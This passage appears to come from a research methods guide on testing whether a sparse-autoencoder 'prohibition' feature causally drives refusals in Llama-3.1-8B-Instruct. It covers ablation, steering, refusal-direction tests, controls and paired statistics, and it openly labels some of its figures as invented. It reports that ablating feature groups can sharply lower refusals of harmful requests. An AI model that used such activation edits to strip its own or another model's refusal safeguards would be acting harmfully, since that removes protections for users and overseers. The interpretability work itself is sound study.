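### Step 5: trace the effect through the refusal direction

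If the feature changes refusals in Step 4, the researcher can check whether the effect passes through the refusal direction. Only attention in a later layer can carry the effect to the closing markers, so the researcher has to look for a change in that direction from layer 12 onwards.

The test repeats the Step 4 run but holds the refusal direction at its original strength. At the closing markers in each later layer, the edit is

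h′ = h + (q − r·h) r

where r has length 1 and q is the projection onto r in the unedited run. The share of the effect that passes through r is

share = (rise − rise with r held) / rise

For example, suppose the feature raises the refusal rate from 0.40 to 0.50, but only to 0.42 when the refusal direction r is held fixed. The share of the rise that depends on r is then (0.10 − 0.02)/0.10, or 0.8. Holding a random direction fixed in the same way would show whether the extra editing alone reduces the rise. If the share is close to zero, the feature may work through one of the other refusal directions that earlier studies found, so the researcher should repeat the test with some of those.

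Another test checks whether the word "prohibited" affects refusals through the feature. In an early layer, the researcher finds the direction that separates "prohibited" from "permitted" and sets the activation along it to the "permitted" value at that word. This should lower refusals if the word was raising them. The researcher then restores only feature 110577 in layer 11 to its original value, while keeping the earlier edit in place. The share of the lost refusals that returns estimates how much of the word's effect passes through the feature.

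Che and Li call this downstream rescue. Like ablation and steering, removal and rescue can each miss a real contribution when features can substitute for each other or work only together. Che and Li therefore judge how much a model uses a feature by the larger of the two results.

### Controls

Random directions should match the edit in length and, in a separate comparison, in their effect on next-word probabilities, as in the study of harm words. One kind of random direction may not be enough. In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues' harm-word direction moved refusals 8.3 points the intended way, while a matched random direction moved them 0.5 points the other way. A third direction, made by permuting the signs in the harm-word direction, moved them 2.8 points the intended way. The estimate of the harm-word direction's specific effect therefore depends on which control is used.

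Other SAE features are a closer comparison than random directions. These control features should have labels unrelated to rules or harm, and should be active on the same prompts about as often and as strongly as feature 110577. Some earlier comparisons used inactive control features, which would make feature 110577 seem unusual just because it is active.

The researcher should also run the same test on a harm feature. Earlier experiments suggest that this feature should affect refusals, so if it has no effect on requests like the one about a stabbing, the test is probably too weak to find an effect of prohibition. The researcher can also hold the harm feature at its ordinary value while changing feature 110577. If the change then no longer affects refusals, feature 110577 probably acts through the harm feature.

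Tasks unrelated to refusal show whether the edit damages the model, as steering a refusal feature did in O'Brien and colleagues' work. A useful addition to the usual arithmetic and science questions is to ask the model to summarise a notice about a phone ban. If ablating the feature makes the model stop mentioning the ban, the edit has removed information about the prohibition. If the model still mentions it, at least some of that information remains, perhaps in other features.

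Because backup features may take over, the researcher should ablate groups of features as well as single ones. A group could start with the feature being tested and feature 124663, the legal-disclaimer feature that Neuronpedia lists in the same SAE, then add the features most similar to these two. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that ablating one group of 250 features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of prompts about the model itself unchanged, while ablating random features had no effect. *REINS* (2026), which steers models toward refusal, likewise favors a method that edits several layers, arguing that a single feature is too small for a signal spread across them.

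Ablating a group of features can also fail to change the model's answer. Munigety studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with one of two names. Ablating a feature specific to one name weakened the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73 on the same scale. The model still chose correctly on 98 percent of prompts after fifteen such features were ablated together, so the features contributed to the answer but the model usually didn't need them. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects, so the SAE's most specific prohibition feature may not be the one that affects refusal most. The study covers one small model and one task, but a prohibition feature could easily behave the same way, and a researcher who counted only changed replies would miss its contribution.

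### What pairing the prompts changes

Suppose that ablating feature 110577 lowers the refusal rate from 0.40 to 0.36 on 400 prompts, with one reply to each. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below. If the researcher compared two separate sets of 400 prompts, the 95 percent margin on the drop would be

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 400 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 400) ≈ 0.07

The interval for the drop runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, which includes zero, so the researcher couldn't tell the drop from chance. Reducing the margin of error to 0.04 would take about 1,130 prompts in each set.

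If both runs use the same 400 prompts, the researcher can compare each prompt with itself. Prompts that Llama refuses both times, or answers both times, then add no noise. Let a be the number of prompts that change from refusal to answer, c the number that change from answer to refusal, and n the total. Then

drop = (a − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(a + c − (a − c)² / n) / n

A fall from 160 refusals to 144 means that a is 16 more than c. The margin still depends on how many prompts changed in total:

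| Refusal to answer (a) | Answer to refusal (c) | Drop | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.016 to 0.064 |
| 48 | 32 | 0.04 | −0.004 to 0.084 |

Suppose 20 replies switch from refusing to complying and 4 switch the other way. An exact McNemar test computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The probability is about 0.002 here and about 0.09 for a split of 48 to 32, so only the first drop in refusals is clearly above zero. Pairing helps most when the ablation changes few replies and nearly all of them in the same direction. Chance differences between runs should go about equally both ways.

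Che and Li tested the unfamiliar-names feature at natural strength on 400 questions. The model changed from answering to declining on 18 questions and from declining to answering on 12, a net increase in declining of 1.5 percentage points. Pairing the responses to each question gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with about 6.7 if they had used separate sets of questions. Even with pairing, the interval includes zero.

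To use pairing, the researcher has to save the verdict for every prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept individual verdicts for only one of their three conditions, so they had to report wider, unpaired intervals for some comparisons. With ten replies per prompt, the researcher should compute a refusal rate for each prompt and then compare those rates. Treating the 4,000 replies as independent would make the interval too narrow, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree.

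### What each result would allow one to conclude

Each conclusion below applies to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to this layer and editing method, and to prompts like those in the test. "Natural doses" are values the feature reaches on real text.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ablation lowers refusals, natural doses raise them, and holding the refusal direction cancels the rise | The feature contributes to ordinary refusals through the refusal direction |
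| Ablation lowers refusals and natural doses raise them, but holding the refusal direction changes little | The feature contributes by another route |
| The feature's effect disappears when a harm feature is held at its ordinary value | The feature affects refusal mainly by changing how strongly the model represents harm |
| Ablation lowers refusals, but natural doses do nothing | The feature probably works only together with others, such as a harm feature |
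| Natural doses raise refusals, but ablation does nothing | The feature can cause refusals, but the model has other ways to produce them, possibly including backups |
| Only doses far above the natural range raise refusals | The feature can control refusal, but there is no evidence that it causes ordinary refusals |
| Ablating the feature does nothing, but ablating a group of prohibition features lowers refusals and ablating a matched random group does not | Prohibition contributes to refusal through several features |
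| The feature predicts refusals, but neither ablation nor natural doses change them | The association probably comes from a shared cause, from the refusal itself or from the choice of prompts, though an effect smaller than the margin remains possible |
| Stock refusal phrases become rarer, but the judge still finds as many refusals | The feature affects the wording of refusals, not the decision |
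| Equally active, unrelated features change refusals as much | The effect isn't specific to prohibition |
| The harm feature and the refusal direction also have no effect | The test is too weak to support a conclusion |
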